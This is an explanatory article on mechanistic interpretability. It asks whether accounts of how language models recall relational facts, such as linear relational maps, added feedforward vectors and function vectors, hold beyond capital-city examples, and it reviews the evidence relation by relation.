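# Do relational and knowledge-editing mechanisms in language models hold across many relations?

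## What is a relation inside a language model, and what does it mean for a mechanism to generalise?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. In the process it also learns facts. Many models complete "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", although no programmer gave them a table of capitals. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside such networks, has produced several simple accounts of how models do this. In these accounts, the model adds a fixed vector, applies a linear map, or relies on a few particular components. Researchers have often tested them on only a few kinds of fact, commonly countries and their capitals. Experiments are needed to find out whether an account that fits capitals also fits employers, mothers, instruments and past tenses, and this question can be divided into several narrower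 ones.

In this literature, a relation is a type of link between a subject and an object, such as "has capital" or "plays the instrument". A single fact is written as a triple (subject, relation, object), a notation that symbolic AI used for decades before neural language models existed. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) as its running example. Another fact with the same relation is (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba).

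These two facts count as instances of one relation, to begin with, because a researcher grouped them that way. Hernandez and colleagues collected subject–object pairs for 47 relations, wrote prompt templates such as "[subject] plays the", and kept only the pairs for which the model under study completed the prompt correctly. The network may not use one computation for all the prompts that share a template. It might use one for every musician, the same one for musicians and athletes, or different ones for famous and obscure trumpeters.

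### From prompt to predicted token

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the" and GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter open model on which Hernandez and colleagues ran most of their experiments. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. From then on every token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and the layers of the network only ever add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer l like this, leaving out a rescaling operation:

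hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the stream after layer l, and h′ₗ is the stream after that layer's attention has added its output but before the feedforward layer has added its own. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the positions up to the current one and adds a weighted, transformed mix of their vectors, which is how information moves between words. The feedforward layer (MLP in the formula) applies the same nonlinear function at each position separately, and earlier research links these layers to the retrieval of facts. After the last layer, the output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A further step turns the logits into probabilities.

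"Davis" is the last token of the subject. Hernandez and colleagues adopt an account from earlier work in which the first layers add facts about Davis to the vector at that position, such as that he played the trumpet and was born in Alton, Illinois. In this account, by about halfway through the network the vector, called the subject representation, holds all the information the model needs to state any of these facts. The words "plays the" determine which fact is relevant. Attention heads in later layers move that information to the final position, where the output layer gives "trumpet" the highest score. GPT-J continued the prompt with "trumpet in his band".

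A relational mechanism is an account of how a model gets from its representation of a subject to the object. Hernandez and colleagues propose a linear relational embedding (LRE), which replaces that whole computation with one matrix and one constant vector per relation. They use first-token scoring, which counts a prediction as correct if its first token matches that of the correct object, so "New Delhi" could be accepted for "New York".

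### What the tools can and cannot prove

The logit lens applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to see which token ranks highest. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) did this with GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, on a question about Poland's capital. The top token was "Poland" at layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a finer version that decodes the contribution of a single head or neuron, which is possible because the residual stream is a sum. These results are easy to over-interpret. Middle layers may hold information in a format that the output layer cannot decode properly, so gibberish at layer 6 does not prove that the fact is missing there. Barez and colleagues also point out that the lens shows only that a token can be recovered,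 and later layers may not use it.

Probes have the same gap. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as which instrument a musician plays. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the method's shortcomings, including that the probe may learn the task itself. The usual check is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its score from the first. A score of 90% on real instruments is very little evidence if the second probe scores 85% on shuffled ones. Even when the second probe scores low, the model may not use the property. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), networks encoded properties incidentally, and probes beat chance by a wide margin even where the property varied as random noise. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a consensus that when a linear probe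 finds nothing, this shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher looked.

Researchers have to intervene on a model to learn what information it uses. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, save an internal vector, and insert it into a run on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If inserting a vector from the Louvre run moves the Colosseum answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that vector contains information about the landmark. What the experiment can detect depends on how the two prompts differ. Researchers can trace the subject by changing the landmark, or trace the relation by keeping the Colosseum and changing "in the city of" to "in the country of". The experiment can't detect components that respond the same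 way to both prompts.

The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. Restoring a vector from the intact prompt in a run on the altered one tests whether that vector is sufficient to bring the answer back. Putting an altered vector into the intact run tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can disagree. If an answer needs two heads working together, breaking either one ruins the answer, but restoring only one does nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was elsewhere, but the two-head case shows that this inference can be wrong. A late component can also look sufficient simply because everything before it ran on the intact prompt. In the experiments in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the interpretation also depended on the metric and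 the method of corrupting the prompt.

Ablation is a blunter intervention. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and checks how the model's answer changes. If the model no longer gets the Colosseum answer right, the component mattered, but it could have been handling the landmark, the grammar or the fact that the sentence is in English. If the answer barely changes, a backup component may have compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components restored about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was.

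Even a clean patching result on capital-city prompts does not show how the model handles other kinds of prompts. Locating a component also does not explain what it computes.

### How subjects and objects pair up

Relations also differ in a way that has nothing to do with neural networks. Cardinality describes how subjects and objects pair up:

- One-to-one: a country has one capital, and a capital belongs to one country (near enough).
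- Many-to-one: Balzac has one nationality, French, which he shares with millions.
- One-to-many: Apple makes many products, and each product has one maker.
- Many-to-many: Switzerland has several official languages, and German is official in several countries.

The label depends on how the researcher writes the relation down. Reversing "company makes product" gives "product comes from company", which is many-to-one. "Plays the instrument" is many-to-many in reality, but it becomes many-to-one in a dataset that lists only one instrument per musician.

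A relation's cardinality affects scores whatever mechanism the model uses. With one-to-many relations, a model can give a true answer that the dataset doesn't list. With many-to-one relations, guessing can score well. There are only a handful of continents, so naming the most common one for every landmark will often be right, though this strategy doesn't work for the names of chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues therefore plot a random-guess baseline for each relation separately.

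### Four claims in one word

A statement that a mechanism "generalises" can mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a mechanism generalises if it works on new subjects. For example, we can fit a map on eight musicians, freeze it, and test it on other musicians.

Refitting tests whether the method generalises, by fitting the same kind of map to examples of another relation and checking whether it works. Hernandez and colleagues did this for all 47 of their relations, and in 48% of them the fitted map gave the right object for most subjects. For "company CEO", no linear method they tried matched GPT-J's own predictions more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly.

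Transfer is a stricter requirement. A single fitted object, whether a vector, a matrix or a list of heads, must work unchanged on a held-out relation, meaning one that was not used to find, fit or tune it.

Recurrence, finally, is about models: the finding shows up again in a network with a different size, architecture or training set.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the first three can differ. Each row is a map fitted on one relation, and each cell gives the percentage of new subjects for which that map produces the model's own answer.

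| Map fitted on | Tested on "has capital" | Tested on "plays the instrument" | Tested on "has CEO" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "has capital" | 86 | 2 | 0 |
| "plays the instrument" | 1 | 74 | 0 |
| "has CEO" | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The map fitted to capitals works on new countries but not on the other relations. Fitting a new map works for instruments but not for chief executives. A paper that averaged only the diagonal, where each map is tested on the relation it was fitted to, would report 55% accuracy, which doesn't describe any of the three relations.

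This failure to transfer is expected, since nothing about a map from countries to cities would make it turn a trumpeter into a trumpet. The test is useful when someone claims that a fitted object is general, for instance that one set of heads serves all factual questions. It also needs a held-out relation that differs substantially from the one used for fitting. Hernandez and colleagues list "country capital city" and "country largest city" as two relations, but for many countries the answer is the same city, so a map fitted on one could succeed on the other and provide very little evidence of generality.

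Recurrence is also ambiguous, because it isn't obvious what counts as the same mechanism in two networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five kinds of match: components may do the same job, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight space. He tested two of these on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding token, in four small Pythia models with nine random starting points each. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but their position in the network varied a good deal more than their timing. A claim that a particular head in a particular layer handles capitals is therefore unlikely to hold in other models, even if every model has some head that does.

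Hernandez and colleagues found something similar for relations. They fitted new maps in GPT2-XL and LLaMA-13B and compared which relations the maps captured well in each model. The ranking in GPT-J correlated at 0.85 with the one in GPT2-XL and at 0.71 with the one in LLaMA-13B, and the latter two correlated with each other at 0.58. So the same relations tend to be easy or hard across models, though each map is specific to its model. Three models, all now old, are a small sample. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the degree to which findings carry over to other models "a somewhat open question", and notes that most work had covered only three model families.

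### Why capital cities are a risky test case

Capitals are about the most favourable relation to test, because they pair one-to-one with countries and the questions are easy to write and check. The linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues agreed with GPT-J on 84 to 87% of capitals, depending on the wording of the prompt. That figure rests on 24 countries, eight of which went into each fit. Testing only capitals could have led them to conclude that GPT-J recalls facts linearly, while testing only chief executives could have led another team to conclude the opposite.

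Merullo and colleagues risked this mistake but checked for it. Their three main tasks, including capitals, are all one-to-one, and in each the logit lens showed the answer replacing the subject, as when Warsaw replaces Poland. They then tried three many-to-one or many-to-many relations, and on average the pattern did not appear.

This mistake can misdirect knowledge edits. A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes a model give a new object for one subject and relation, and researchers often use a patching experiment to choose which layers to edit. If the experiment used one kind of fact, such as capitals, and the edit changes another kind, the chosen layers may matter much less for the edited fact. Testing on capitals would not reveal the problem.

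## Do feedforward layers answer relational questions by adding a fixed vector?

The idea that adding one vector could represent a whole relation is older than today's language models. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that relations between words often matched the differences between their word embeddings, which give each word a single vector based on the words that appear near it in text. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If capitals work the same way, subtracting "Poland" from "Warsaw" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "China" from "Beijing".

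Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, tested how many relations behave like this. To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the method picks the word whose vector has the smallest angle to

c − a + b

The search excludes a, b and c, which helps the method because the computed point may still be closest to c. One typical mistake suggests that this happens. For the analogy "cherry is to red as potato is to what?", their count-based embeddings gave "potatoes" instead of "brown".

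The most popular benchmark of the time, the Google analogy test, had only 15 relations, and countries with their capitals made up 56.72% of its semantic questions. Gladkova and colleagues built a broader one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), with 40 relations and 50 word pairs for each. GloVe, a widely used kind of embedding, scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. Their best embeddings built from word co-occurrence counts scored 22.1% on BATS, with very different results across relations:

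| Relation | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Greece, Athens | 77 |
| Noun to regular plural | student, students | 71 |
| Verb to past tense | follow, followed | 32 |
| Male to female | actor, actress | 25 |
| Person to nationality | Lincoln, American | 10 |
| Noun to noun + "less" | life, lifeless | 0 |
| Animal to shelter | fox, den | 0 |

Capitals again score highest. Nationality, a many-to-one relation, scores poorly, but the one-to-one relation between words like "life" and "lifeless" scores even lower, so cardinality can't be the whole explanation. Word frequency may be part of it, since Gladkova and colleagues suspected that the "-less" words were too rare in their corpus. A score of zero shows only that this particular sum doesn't retrieve the information, which the embedding may still contain.

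### From Poland to Warsaw

A word embedding has one vector per word, while a language model updates its vectors at every layer. Merullo and colleagues looked for the same kind of vector arithmetic in language models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. Their prompts gave the model one worked example, then a new question of the same type.

They divided the logit lens results at the answer position into three stages. In argument formation, the subject is the top token. The model has brought the subject to the answer position, much as a programmer fills in x before calling get_capital(x). In function application, the answer replaces the subject as the top token, as "Warsaw" replaces "Poland" at layer 19 of GPT2-Medium. In saturation, the answer stays the top token for the remaining layers.

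The third stage depends partly on the choice of measure. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) repeated the analysis using probabilities instead of ranks. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the probability of the capital fell in the last layers, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Ranks don't show this drop if the capital remains the top token. Lv and colleagues attributed the drop to final-layer components that push the model towards common, safe words. When they counteracted those components, the average probability of the right capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

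Merullo and colleagues traced the switch at layer 19 to the feedforward layer. The stream at the answer position decodes to "Poland" before the layer adds its output and to "Warsaw" afterwards. Two mechanisms could explain this. The layer might look up Poland and add a vector for Warsaw, in which case it would need a different vector for every country. Or it might add roughly the same vector for every country, one that turns any country into its capital.

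To tell these apart, they saved the layer's output from the Poland question, then ran the model on unrelated text, a repeating series of words that contained no request for a capital. At the point where the model was about to predict a country, such as China, they replaced the feedforward output with the saved vector. The model should become more likely to predict "Warsaw" if the vector mainly encodes Warsaw, but should predict "Beijing" if the vector encodes the step from country to capital.

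In GPT2-Medium, the correct capital of the new country became the top token in 21.3% of cases. Merullo and colleagues also tested a vector from an uppercasing prompt, a task that turns a word like "silver" into "Silver", and one from a past-tense prompt. These made the intended word the top token in 53.5% and 7.8% of cases, respectively. The intended word often moved up the ranking without reaching first place. The effects were weaker in GPT-J.

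The 21.3% is better evidence than it might look. The unrelated text gives the model no reason to name any capital, and a vector that only encoded Warsaw would not produce Beijing. So at least part of the layer's output is common to different countries. But the insertion fails for almost four countries in five, and for more than nine verbs in ten. Some of these failures could come from the way the vector was obtained, since one run's output also contains whatever else the layer was adding for that prompt. An average over many countries would be a cleaner estimate of the common part. (Function vectors, which also come from prompts with worked examples, use averaging.)

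When Merullo and colleagues removed feedforward layers near the end of the network, the model lost much of its ability to give answers it had to recall or transform, but it did far better when it only had to copy the answer from the prompt. This is good evidence that recall depends on late feedforward layers. It isn't evidence that those layers add a fixed vector, because removing layers that looked up each country's capital separately would have the same effect.

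### Relations without the switch

Merullo and colleagues tested six further tasks in an appendix, including the only three relations they tried that are not one-to-one. On average, the switch from subject to answer did not appear in those three. Results were also mostly negative for noun plurals, which do pair one-to-one. In the abstract of the published version, they write that models' strategies "can sometimes reduce to familiar and even intuitive algorithms", and the appendix results are a reason to take the "sometimes" seriously.

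The switch was missing for questions about people's nationalities even though the model answered 73.2% of them correctly, so low accuracy doesn't explain this failure. It might explain some of the others, because when the model gets most questions wrong, there is little successful recall to observe.

Multi-token subjects are harder to rule out. The logit lens ranks single tokens, and a tokenizer may split a surname like "Balzac" into pieces. The model could bring a good representation of Balzac to the answer position without any single token for "Balzac" ranking near the top, so argument formation could happen without being visible through the lens. Comparing one-token names with longer ones would test this. Inserting the vector would too, because it doesn't require the subject to be visible through the lens.

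The wording of the prompt can also weaken the first stage. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that the country reached a probability of about 50% at layer 9 for prompts like "the capital of Poland is". For the same relation and countries, prompts like "Poland's capital is" gave it only about 5%, and the top prediction at that layer was usually "located". Adding worked examples removed the difference, so wording is less likely to have misled Merullo and colleagues, who always included one. Still, a weak signal through the lens can reflect uncertainty about what kind of word should come next.

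The missing switch could also reflect a real difference between relations. If an attention head carries "French" straight from the subject's position to the end, the answer position never needs to hold "Balzac" first. Something similar happens even with capitals. Lv and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 small that turned some country vectors into capitals by itself, before the feedforward layers acted. Different relations may use different routes, and it would be unsurprising if nationalities used this direct route more than capitals do.

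### Can one vector send two subjects to the same object?

It is tempting to explain the failures with geometry. Adding a fixed vector v is a translation: it moves every point by the same distance in the same direction. Suppose that two subjects, with vectors s₁ and s₂, have the same object, and that the translation must land exactly on the object's vector both times. Then

s₁ + v = s₂ + v, and therefore s₁ = s₂

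Adding the same vector v to the vectors for two different writers can't produce exactly the same vector for "French" unless the writers' vectors were already identical. An exact translation therefore can't represent a many-to-one relation. It can't represent a one-to-many relation either, since s + v is a single point for each subject vector s. Even a one-to-one relation works only if every pair differs by the same v, and the BATS results show that this rarely holds in embeddings.

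A language model has a much easier job than landing on an exact point. It only has to give the right token the highest score. If v is added just before the output layer, and we leave out the final rescaling, the score of a token t with output vector uₜ is

uₜ · (s + v) = uₜ · s + uₜ · v

The second term doesn't contain s. So the added vector gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, the same for every subject. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which v adds 6 points to every nationality and nothing to people's names:

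| Subject | Score of own name | Score of "French" | Score of "Russian" | Top token after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balzac | 9 | 5 | 2 | "French" (11) |
| Hugo | 8 | 4 | 1 | "French" (10) |
| Tolstoy | 9 | 3 | 6 | "Russian" (12) |

Before the addition, the model ranks each writer's own name highest. After the same vector is added in all three cases, the model gives each writer's correct nationality, which is a many-to-one relation. This would look like argument formation followed by function application.

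*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) makes a similar point formally, using an idealised model in which each word vector combines a part for the task, a part for the specific meaning, and noise. In this model, adding a single task vector to the vector of any word belonging to the task gives the right answer, provided that the model picks only the highest-scoring token. The result depends on word vectors having this structure, which is uncertain for real relations.

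So the translation argument doesn't explain why nationalities failed, but it does show what a fixed vector can contribute. In the table, v only makes nationalities more likely than names, so the subject vectors already had to rank "French" above "Russian" for Balzac. Likewise, a vector added at the very end can promote capitals as a group, but something earlier must have favoured Warsaw over Beijing. A vector added at layer 19 of GPT2-Medium can do somewhat more, because the remaining layers can respond nonlinearly to the sum. Hernandez and colleagues included a pure translation among the baselines for their linear maps, so the two can be compared directly across their relations.

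### Later tests of the added vector

Lv and colleagues analyzed the function-application step in the most detail. They studied three sizes of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two versions of Llama-2-7B, mostly using prompts without worked examples. For the task of naming a country's capital, they combined 15 countries with 15 sentence templates to make 225 prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the capital first overtook the country at layer 10, but decoding that feedforward layer's output revealed neither of them. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the output vectors of both. To see what it was doing, they approximated the output as a weighted sum of the vectors that the attention heads and the earlier stream supplied, plus a constant vector b:

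feedforward output ≈ b + w₁a₁ + … + w₁₂a₁₂ + wᵣr

The a's are the outputs of the 12 heads, r is the stream entering the layer, and the w's are single numbers. The constant b is the same for all 225 prompts, which makes it a natural candidate for the fixed vector. Replacing the feedforward outputs with these approximations barely changed the correct capital's average score, which was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other.

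They then projected b onto the plane containing the output vectors for the country and its capital, and compared the projection with the direction from country to capital. The cosine similarity was 0.946, where 1 means identical directions. For the whole feedforward output, it was only 0.361. For b, it was 0.661 in GPT-2 medium and 0.821 in GPT-2 large.

These cosine similarities are less impressive than the same values would be in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because the projection discards everything outside a two-dimensional plane, where chance agreement is common. For any one country, a random direction would score above 0.661 about 27% of the time and above 0.946 about 10% of the time. All the prompts also ask for capitals, so b includes whatever the layer usually adds to such sentences, relevant or not. The fit alone doesn't show how well b would work for a new country. Inserting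 b by itself into unrelated text, as Merullo and colleagues did with a full output, would be a harder test.

OPT-1.3B was an exception. On a prompt about England's capital, the constant at layer 20 pointed from "England" towards the word "not" rather than "London". Its similarity was 0.778 to the direction from "England" to "not", and 0.1 to the direction from "England" to "London". Lv and colleagues therefore warned that each layer must be examined separately, and that the constant doesn't always point from subject to answer.

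Their only other relation was between products and developers. In GPT-2 small, the switch appeared again, at layer 8, with a similarity of 0.635 for the constant. This relation is many-to-one, because a company can develop many products, but the dataset had 14 products from 14 different developers. The sample was therefore one-to-one and didn't test the case in which Merullo and colleagues found no switch.

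Some of the difficulty may come from looking at the whole hidden vector. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, returned to the embedding-style test in Llama-2-7b, with sums like Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. On raw hidden states, the nearest neighbour was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they first transformed the hidden states using the weights of attention heads that copy a word's meaning. Heads that copy a word's literal form supported a different kind of sum, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. A relation that looks irregular in the full vector can therefore be much more regular in the part that carries meaning or spelling. On the paper's project page, the team suggests that the offset from Greece to Athens may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues extracted from GPT2-Medium. Extracting both vectors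 from one model and swapping them would test this.

The broadest of these later tests covers six tasks. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, used antonyms, synonyms, capitals, English–French translation, products and companies, and people and their sports. They ran six open models with between 6 and 32 billion parameters, on prompts with five worked examples. For each layer they looked for the 30 directions along which the residual stream varied most. Along each direction, they tried to predict the answer's coordinate a from those of the query q and the separator s:

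a = αq + βs + γ

They report R², the share of the variation in a that the equation accounts for. The average R² of the three best directions was between 0.65 and 0.99, depending on the model and task, and 0.02 or less when they shuffled the answers. The person-to-sport task, which is many-to-one, did as well as the capitals task, with scores from 0.94 to 0.99.

This result is compatible with the missing switch for many-to-one relations because the two experiments test different things. A translation fixes the query's weight at 1. The regression lets that weight, α, vary, and a small α brings different queries closer together, as a many-to-one relation requires. The answers in the regression were also already in the prompt, as part of the five worked examples. A good fit therefore shows a regularity among the vectors of words the model had read, not that the model produced an answer by adding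 them. Part of the regularity might come from position. If a direction encodes which example a word belongs to, the query, separator and answer of each example will have related coordinates whatever the relation is. Shuffling the answers would break that link too, so a worse fit after shuffling would not rule out position as an explanation.

Lee and Vijayan intervened on four of the models, using three of the tasks. They disturbed the last separator along the three best-fitting directions in five middle or late layers, and separately along the three worst-fitting directions with a disturbance of the same size. Disturbing the best-fitting directions changed the answer in 70 to 100% of trials for every combination of model and task except Gemma 3 on products and companies, where it changed 9%. Disturbing the worst-fitting directions changed 0 to 25% of answers. The best-fitting directions clearly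 affect the output. Inserting a vector that produces the right answer would be stronger evidence than disrupting an answer, but they did not take a vector from one person's sport and use it to produce another's.

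## Can a vector taken from a few examples carry any relation?

Language models can work out a task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow", even though nothing in the prompt asks for a colour. In October 2023, two teams reported that a single vector from inside such a run can replace the examples. When they inserted it into a run on "Corn →" alone, the model usually did the same task.

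### How to build the vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, take the vector from the residual stream. They run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and save the stream at the last arrow after layer L. Then they run the model on "Corn →" alone and replace the stream at the arrow after layer L with the saved vector, which they call a task vector. They use a dummy query because a vector saved from a run on "Corn" might already contain the answer, "Yellow". They choose L by measuring accuracy on separate development data.

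Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, build theirs from attention heads. For each task, they average every head's output at the last token over 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and patch in one head's average from the intact prompts. If the correct answer becomes more probable, that head carries information about the task. They repeat this for every head, average the effects across tasks, and keep the heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J they keep 10 of 448. The function vector for a task t is

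v(t) = Σ ā(l, j, t), summed over the heads (l, j) in A

where ā(l, j, t) is the average output of head j in layer l on prompts for that task, and A is the set of chosen heads. A is the same for every task, and only the averages change. Todd and colleagues add this vector to the stream at the last token, usually about a third of the way through the network.

Choosing heads made a large difference. Over six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly with no vector and no examples, 9.5% with an average of the whole residual stream added, and 57.5% with the function vector. The 9.5% result doesn't contradict Hendel and colleagues, who replace the stream instead of adding to it.

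### Accuracy task by task

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, four of them factual relations, on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters: three LLaMA models, three Pythia models and GPT-J. All the answers were single tokens. Here are the percentages for LLaMA-13B:

| Task | No vector, no examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17 | 84 | 86 |
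| Person to native language | 2 | 76 | 88 |
| Location to continent | 1 | 70 | 80 |
| Location or person to religion | 10 | 74 | 84 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 0 | 96 | 96 |
| Verb to past tense | 1 | 100 | 98 |
| Noun to plural | 24 | 84 | 88 |
| Antonym | 19 | 74 | 80 |
| English to Spanish | 5 | 78 | 82 |
| English to French | 15 | 70 | 84 |
| Spanish to English | 29 | 76 | 88 |
| French to English | 25 | 54 | 72 |
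| Letter to uppercase | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Letter to lowercase | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Next letter | 31 | 100 | 94 |
| Previous letter | 5 | 34 | 50 |
| First item of a list | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Last item of a list | 7 | 70 | 92 |

The language, continent and religion relations are many-to-one, and their scores are only somewhat lower than those for capitals. But these scores are hard to interpret, because always guessing the most common answer can score well on such relations, and Hendel and colleagues don't report how often that guess would be right.

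"Previous letter" was the weakest task, with vector scores from 22 to 56% across the seven models. The models often got it wrong with examples too, so the vector doesn't account for all the errors. Two other results show clearer failures of the vector. GPT-J converted every letter to lowercase with examples but only 46% with the vector. Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish with examples and 26% with the vector.

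Todd and colleagues tested 40 tasks on GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and three sizes of Llama 2. Nine of the tasks are factual relations: capitals, currencies, landmarks and their countries, national parks and their countries or US states, products and companies, and people's instruments, occupations and sports. Only capitals was among the six tasks they studied most closely. They scored only the first token of each answer and mostly kept only questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so their scores measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. On the 34 tasks outside those six, the average score was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

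They also inserted the vectors into ordinary sentences. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in percent. The sentence was "When you think of x," for capitals and "The word 'x', means" for the rest.

| Task | Question format, with vector | Sentence, no vector | Sentence, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 7.4 | 72.4 |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5 | 5.6 | 94.3 |
| Antonym | 48.2 | 1.5 | 55.2 |
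| Noun to plural | 47.0 | 0.0 | 82.9 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| Verb to past tense | 19.7 | 0.0 | 49.3 |

The sentence test is more lenient, since the answer can appear anywhere in the next five tokens (ten for capitals). This leniency may explain some of the improvement in past tenses. Still, the vectors don't depend on the format of the prompts they came from.

In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on four tasks: synonyms, sentiment, lowercasing a word's first letter, and matching people to their sports. The last is a factual relation that GPT-J could complete from examples. When Todd and colleagues decoded the person-to-sport vector with the output layer, the top tokens were "basketball", "football", "soccer", "baseball" and "tennis". So the vector indicated the kind of answer, but that wasn't enough for GPT-J to pick the right sport.

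These results don't include a properly held-out factual relation. Todd and colleagues chose the heads by averaging over 18 tasks on which GPT-J did better than always giving the most common answer, then tested the vectors on the same kind of tasks. The vectors also improved GPT-J's performance at picking an item from a list, which wasn't used to choose the heads, and this is some evidence that the heads are general. Testing whether they work for unseen factual relations would require choosing the heads without using any such relation.

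### Combining vectors

If function vectors represent tasks, adding and subtracting them might produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They made vectors for copying the last item, naming the capital of the first item, and copying the first item, then combined them:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

The resulting combined vector should make the model answer "Paris". In GPT-J, it gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector taken directly from examples of the task and 32% for the examples themselves. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the combined vector was right 37% of the time and the direct one 73%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, both exceeded 90%. Translating the last item into French never worked well, and the best combined vector was right only 17% of the time. Whether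 a task can be composed therefore depends on the model as well as the relation.

Each of these combinations pairs a rule for choosing an item with a rule for transforming it. None of them chains two factual relations, such as finding a landmark's country and then that country's capital.

### What one vector can't do

A fixed bonus for each token can handle many-to-one relations but not antonyms. Suppose that, before the addition, the input word outscores its antonym by 4 points, whether the input is "big" or "small". To turn "big" into "small", the bonus for "small" must exceed the bonus for "big" by more than 4 points. Turning "small" into "big" requires the reverse, so no single set of bonuses can do both.

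Todd and colleagues make a similar argument about exact offsets and extend it to longer cycles. Their "next item" vector made GPT-J answer "Sunday" with "Monday", "December" with "January" and "z" with "a". The vector had almost no effect when added in the last third or so of the network, whereas the feedforward outputs of Merullo and colleagues worked best late. A vector that worked by giving fixed bonuses should also work when added just before the output layer, so the function vector must depend on later layers responding to it nonlinearly.

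Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for a limit that would apply even with those later layers. They conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single example, formed by blending the original ones. In the simplified transformers they analyse, a model given one example pair (a, b) answers a query x by multiplying it by the matrix W = baᵀ, so that

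Wx = b(a · x)

Every output is then a multiple of b, which means the matrix has rank one. If a task must work in both directions, then Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must be multiples of b, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. The only possible two-way tasks are therefore copying the input and negating it.

To test this on a real model, they mixed familiar tasks with their inverses. A prompt might contain "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is "d". These are Llama-7B's percentages with ten examples or with the vector taken from them:

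| Pair | Vector, forwards only | Vector, backwards only | Examples, both mixed | Vector, both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| English and Italian | 78 | 74 | 70 | 47 |

The model handles each direction separately but mostly fails when they are mixed. Its 55% on letters is close to chance because, as Dong and colleagues found, it could predict the right letter but not whether it should be uppercase or lowercase. Antonyms were an exception, at 73% with the vector and 83% with examples. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating an antonym as the negative of a word's vector, which the theory allows.

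The evidence that the vector fails is more convincing than the explanation for why. Taken literally, the explanation would also rule out turning Poland into Warsaw and China into Beijing, since a matrix whose outputs are all multiples of b couldn't do both. Yet one task vector does this well, so the rest of the network must be supplying the answers. The claim that a vector acts like one example also fits some tasks better than others. In Llama-13B, a vector alone scored 68.8% on factual tasks and one ordinary example scored 69.5%, but on word forms the vector scored 85.2% and the example 56.2%.

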